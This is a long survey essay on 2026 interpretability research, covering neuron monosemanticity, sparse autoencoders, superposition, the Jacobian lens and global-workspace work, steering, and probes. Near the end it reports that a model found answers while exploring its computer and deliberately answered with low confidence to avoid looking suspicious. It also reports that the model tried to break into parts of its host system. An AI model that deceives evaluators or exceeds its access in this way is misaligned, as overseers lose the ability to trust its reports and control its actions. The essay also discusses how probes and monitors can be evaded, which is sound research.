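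In 2023 this kind of reading looked hopeless. Nick Cammarata recalls the evidence in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A well-known neuron in an image classifier fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron with seemingly unrelated uses polysemantic. Anthropic's researchers scored the neurons of a small language model from 0 to 14 on how well a person could explain them, and the median score was 0. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

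Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, announced in October 2026 that he had changed his mind. Based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many of these also have minor related uses. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

Cammarata explains the apparent mixtures by proposing that a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training, a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron, responding to both "iy" and "do it yourself", might conclude that the network had combined them at random.

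Cammarata reinterprets the older evidence from image models in the same way. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car detector whose signal seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car signal there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it, and that he knows of no other published circuit of that kind. He also thinks researchers misread the standard examples of polysemantic neurons, including the best known, the cat-and-car neuron. In his view, crowding in the late layers made neurons respond to neighbouring features, and weak tools made the problem look worse. When he retrained the image model InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, but the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer, compared with almost none in the original.

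The retraining is good evidence that some of the mess came from the design. The 90% figure is weaker evidence. It comes from a different model and a different test than the 1.7% figure, so the two cannot be compared to measure progress. It also depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata says it changes with the threshold for weak activations. For example, a "Titanic" neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An investigator who counts loosely related responses as one job could make many neurons seem to have a single job, so the descriptions need a test that does not depend on the investigator's judgment of what is related.

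### Testing the descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each one. Another model, given only the description, could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Its token-by-token guesses at the neuron's activation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. It could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

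The 95% is the least impressive of these numbers, because random text is an easy comparison. Anyone who knew that a neuron had something to do with Colorado could pick out the relevant passages. Writing a record-breaking text is harder, and it passes the test of control that earlier sections applied to circuits.

Critics have asked how far the results extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the results are based on, since people need explanations most when a model does something unexpected. The post proposes testing the method on nonsense, on prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests judging an explanation by whether it tells people more than they could learn by reading the prompt.

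Another group repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models. For inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the question was how many neurons a model must keep on each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number:

| Family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
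| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma model had one clear function, a full account of a single token would involve 286,000 of them. This matters for anyone who hopes to understand the model by reading its neurons, though it does not contradict Cammarata's claim about single neurons. The group also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' clarity came from the router, because it sent similar tokens to the same neurons. They had not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire tested.

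A model may need far fewer neurons for a particular answer than for its skill as a whole. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits directly through neurons and found them as sparse as circuits made of extracted features, the main alternative to neurons.

Some neurons also make more sense when researchers look at what they add to the residual stream, and not just at what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely, but an automated description of what activates it did not mention John. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of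 cases or fewer. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT, the network looked simpler once researchers asked a better question about it.

### Why researchers began to extract features

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons had been superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. Two units are enough to show how this works. Feature A is the direction (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87), like three spokes of a wheel 120 degrees apart. To read off a feature, the next layer multiplies the units' activations by the numbers in that feature's direction and adds the results:

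| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

If the next layer replaces negative numbers with zero, it recovers any single feature perfectly. When A and B occur together, it recovers each at half strength. The arrangement therefore works well if most features are absent most of the time, which is plausible for features like the Golden Gate Bridge. But someone who watched only unit 1 would see it respond to all three features and might call it meaningless.

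Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, compared with a half in the example, so a large network could represent a huge number of features with little interference between any two.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the activations x of the model under study and turns them into a much longer list f, whose entries cannot be negative. From f it then has to rebuild the original activations. Training reduces the sum

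(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (sum of the entries in f)

The second term is a penalty that pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets its strength. In the example, the activations (1, 0) could come from one unit of A, or from two units of A, one of B and one of C, because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty is 1 for the simpler description and 4 for the other, so training favours the simpler one. Researchers then name each entry by looking at the texts that activate it.

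The early results were exciting. The blog Astral Codex Ten mentions a feature for "God" in a model with just 512 neurons. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude Sonnet, then its middle-sized model. According to a summary in *i am the golden gate bridge*, these features responded to the same subject in different languages and in pictures, and the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was close to others about San Francisco and California.

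### Why the features vary

The same survey reports that different teams then extracted different features from the same model. The penalty can cause this. Suppose A means "red" and B means "square", and red squares are common. A sparse autoencoder with three entries has to describe a red square as one unit of A plus one of B, at a penalty of 2. With a fourth entry, it can give "red square" its own direction, (0.5, 0.87), which reduces the penalty to 1. It will therefore tend to learn "red square" as a feature even if the model always handles colour and shape separately. The features it learns depend on how many entries the researchers allow, how strong they make the penalty and which texts they use. They also depend on the random weights that training starts from, because with thousands of entries, many different sets of features are nearly equally good.

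Some features also turned out to be vaguer than their names suggested. Astral Codex Ten says a "God" feature might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a set of tests for controlling language models and detecting concepts in them.

A perfect list of features would not solve everything either. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still treat neurons as polysemantic. They point out that features have to share the residual stream, so they appear connected even when the connection does nothing useful. In the example above, a part of the network that adds A will always change the reading for B by −0.5. If A and B are never relevant to each other, this number is a side effect of sharing two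 units, but it looks like a real connection in the weights. In an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the calculated connections between features went unused across millions of tokens.

The two sides may partly be describing different parts of the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where every layer's results have to fit into one list, but not in the neurons. One of her reasons is noise. If a hundred other features are active in those 4,096 dimensions, their small overlaps add up to about 10/64, or 0.16, and every further round of mixing would add more. If she is right, Cammarata's neurons could be clean while the residual stream still needed untangling, but her argument draws on small models, not measurements of large ones.

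Even without superposition, a neuron may look like a mixture because the investigator has no name for the one thing it represents. In the discussion of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a reader imagines an investigator who has no name for entropy, sees that it sometimes goes up when two gases mix, and decides that it "must be polysemantic". If a neuron represented entropy, neither a sparse autoencoder nor a longer list of examples would help her much, because the neuron would already represent one thing.

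### A workspace borrowed from psychology

Anthropic's largest interpretability study of 2026 took its main concept from theories of the human mind. In the 1980s, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace" that all of them can use. People can report what is in the workspace, hold it in mind and reason with it, while habits such as keeping one's balance do not need it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models have something that plays the same role. They took no position on whether a model experiences anything.

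They began with reportability. To find out which words an activation disposes a model to say, they calculated how a tiny change to the residual stream h at one layer would change the final layer, at that token or any later one. Mathematicians call the table of such effects a Jacobian. They averaged it over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(this layer)

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. J is averaged over a thousand varied texts because a single context can create misleading links. In a British account of the Napoleonic Wars, for example, anything that represents "enemy" also makes "France" more likely, but averaging mostly removes that link. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, and the part of the activations it picks out the J-space.

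Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. At its middle layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's values in the directions for "spider" and "ant", so that 0.8 and 0.1, for example, would become 0.1 and 0.8, and left everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

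The J-space holds only a small part of what the model represents about a concept, but that part has most of the influence on reports and reasoning. To show this, the researchers found each concept's direction by another method, split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside, and swapped each part separately:

| Test | Swapping the part inside the J-space | Swapping the rest |
|---|---|---|
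| The model is asked to think of an item, and the new item reaches its top five answers | 59% | 5% |
| The model answers a two-step question using the new middle step | 61% | 28% |

In the item test, the part inside the J-space accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation in a concept's direction. When the researchers also stopped the new concept from re-entering the J-space later, the 28% fell to 6%.

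Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so this routine task didn't depend on the representation. A probe would have detected "Spanish" in all three cases, and only the swap showed when the model was using it.

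### What the workspace idea added

A researcher might have invented the lens and the swaps without having heard of global workspace theory. But the theory gave Gurnee and colleagues reasons to try particular tests, since nothing in the definition of the lens implies that words a model is ready to say should also carry its silent reasoning. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the hypothesis seems to have made useful predictions, but warns against reading too much into explanations that come after the results. It concludes that the J-space is significant whether or not it resembles a global workspace.

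One prediction came from outside the research team before the matching result was known. Two neuroscientists who developed the theory commented on a draft of the study, and *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, records the exchange. In people, a stimulus at the edge of awareness tends either to enter the workspace fully or to fade, which the neuroscientists call ignition. They proposed giving the model graded inputs to see whether it behaved the same way. Gurnee and colleagues blended the model's codes for two countries in varying proportions and put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, where other measurements had placed the start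 of the workspace, they jumped to one country or the other. The researchers could see this without using the lens.

The comparison also fails in other ways. The brain's workspace depends on signals that circulate and sustain themselves, while a transformer passes each token through its layers once. The J-space has no neurons of its own. It can hold about 25 active words, while human working memory holds three or four items, but many of the words overlap, so the number of separate ideas is closer to six.

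It is also unclear how widely the method works. In the commentary, Neel Nanda replicates some of the findings on an open model. But *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that in a much older and smaller model, a simpler method that leaves out J ranked the correct answer higher in all 11 layers. That test calculated J from at most 150 texts, and Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether small models have a workspace, so the failure may be due more to the model than to the method.

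The lens can express concepts only as single tokens from the model's vocabulary. The idea of a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in a text to mislead a model, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. Sometimes the top words make no sense to anyone, and the researchers cannot tell whether they are noise or a real concept without a name.

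### Words and ideas that people don't have yet

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that such gaps are to be expected because people and machines divide up the world differently. They said new words are needed, both for machine concepts that people should learn and for human concepts that machines should learn. A useful word has to be general enough to reuse and precise enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the model's numerical representation of each word. One word controlled the length of answers, and another made repeated answers more varied.

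Both demonstrations taught a machine something people already understood. Lisa Schut and colleagues instead tried to teach people concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in the network's activations that helped explain its choice of moves, and kept those that another network could learn from examples and that games between people did not seem to contain. Then they gave four leading grandmasters chess puzzles, showed them AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, and tested them on new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first puzzles.

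This is the closest people have come to learning an unfamiliar concept from a machine's internal records. But only four players took part, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with unusual puzzles. They also drew on a lifetime of chess concepts, and could pick up an idea from examples without being able to say what it was. By Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's standards for the alien computer, they could use the concept, but it is less clear that they could explain it to someone else in a few paragraphs.

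Much of this work assumes that one direction in a model's activations corresponds to one concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this by steering, or adding a chosen vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. If directions were concepts, adding more of a vector should give more of the same effect. But Hewitt trained a single vector that steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each worked for their own task but produced a third, unrelated behaviour when added together.

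A defender of directions could reply that Hewitt built these vectors to have inconsistent effects, and that a network's natural features might be more consistent. Hewitt answers that nobody has defined "natural", and that vectors found by averaging activations are odd too. The swaps worked in most cases, so his result does not show that the direction for "spider" is an illusion. But a label that is correct at one steering strength may be wrong at another, so anyone who steers a model has to check each setting.

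### Explaining the training instead

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording doubted that a large network can be described briefly. They recommended explaining it by three things that can: the objective that training rewards, the architecture, and the rule that adjusts the weights. On this view, the right concepts are about learning, and what neuron 2760 means is an incidental detail, like the direction one leaf on a tree points.

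Cammarata's essay defends single neurons as units of explanation, yet some of its best evidence concerns how networks are designed and trained. Changing the architecture made an unreadable layer readable, even though the data and the number of weights stayed the same. The history of the "do it yourself" neuron explained uses that looked arbitrary in the finished network. When he trained versions of the image model across a 300-fold range of sizes, small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had neurons for particular kinds. An investigator who knew this pattern could roughly predict what she would find in a network she had not yet examined.

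Ideas about training can also lead to new training methods. If a model reasons silently with concepts that it is ready to put into words, then changing what it would say should change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by teaching a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They never trained its behaviour when uninterrupted, but that improved too. Removing 63 ethics-related words from the trained model's J-space raised its score on a deception test from 0.05 to 0.23, undoing part of the improvement.

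No general theory yet explains how training produces such structures. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) begins with a Darwinian picture in which circuits compete to survive as training adjusts the weights. The predictions of this picture vary widely depending on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment. The essay concludes that these definitions, which seemed like details, are the real problem, and that researchers need a clearer account of the kinds of computation a network contains. This weakens the hope that explaining the training could replace explaining the network, because a theory of how circuits arise still needs a concept of a circuit.

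Learning-based explanations also leave some practical questions open. An engineer who knows the objective, the architecture and the learning rule may be able to explain why models tend to flatter their users, but she cannot tell from this knowledge whether a particular answer is flattery.

### Can people understand these networks at all?

All of these approaches, except explaining only the training, assume that the network contains something a person can understand. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi made this assumption explicit in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, present it as a conjecture, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true.

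The results from language models support a weak version of the claim. People can follow a model's steps from webs to spiders to eight legs, and most neurons seem to have descriptions short enough to read. But researchers found those cases by looking for things they could put into words. Most of the variation in a model's activations lies outside the J-space, and the features there tend to keep track of grammar and position. Nobody knows how much of the rest a person could understand with enough time and the right concepts.

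Machines may also take over some of the understanding. At Goodfire, AI agents ran the experiments and wrote the descriptions, and another model could use them. If no person ever reads most of the 286,000 descriptions that matter for one token, this counts as understanding only on the view that understanding is practical mastery.

### Useful tools without a full explanation

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can explain it, so they use methods that require less understanding. Astral Codex Ten describes a probe that Anthropic built to detect when its model Claude Mythos Preview recognised that it was in a test. The probe was positive 8 to 17% of the time. Building such a probe takes examples of the concept and someone who thought to look for it, but no theory of how the model works. The probe may miss the concept in contexts that the examples left out.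 If developers penalise a model during training whenever a probe detects a forbidden concept, the training may move the concept somewhere the probe can't detect it.

Single neurons can do similar work without labelled examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained for the purpose. The neurons also helped to show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it instead.

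Other tools put activations into sentences, which avoids having to choose a concept in advance. Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone, rewarding the pair for accurate reconstruction. This training does not directly reward true or readable explanations, but the descriptions read like plausible ones and became more informative as training went on. A related tool was used on Mythos, which had come across the answers to a question while exploring the computer it was running on. According to the tool's description, the model would give the right answer with low confidence because too much confidence would "look suspicious", and the model did answer that way.

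These sentences are dangerous partly because they are easy to believe. A describing model can invent details, and an auditor who has only the sentence cannot tell which ones are invented. A description that helps to rebuild an activation might also work as a private code between the two models, in which the words mean something slightly different from what a person would take them to mean.

A correctly named concept can still mislead someone who does not know how the model uses it. When Mythos tried to break into parts of the computer it was running on, Anthropic's researchers found active features for security risks and unsafe code. Blocking those features, which seemed an obvious remedy, made the model more aggressive. The model had apparently been using them to recognise that an action was a security risk and should not go ahead.
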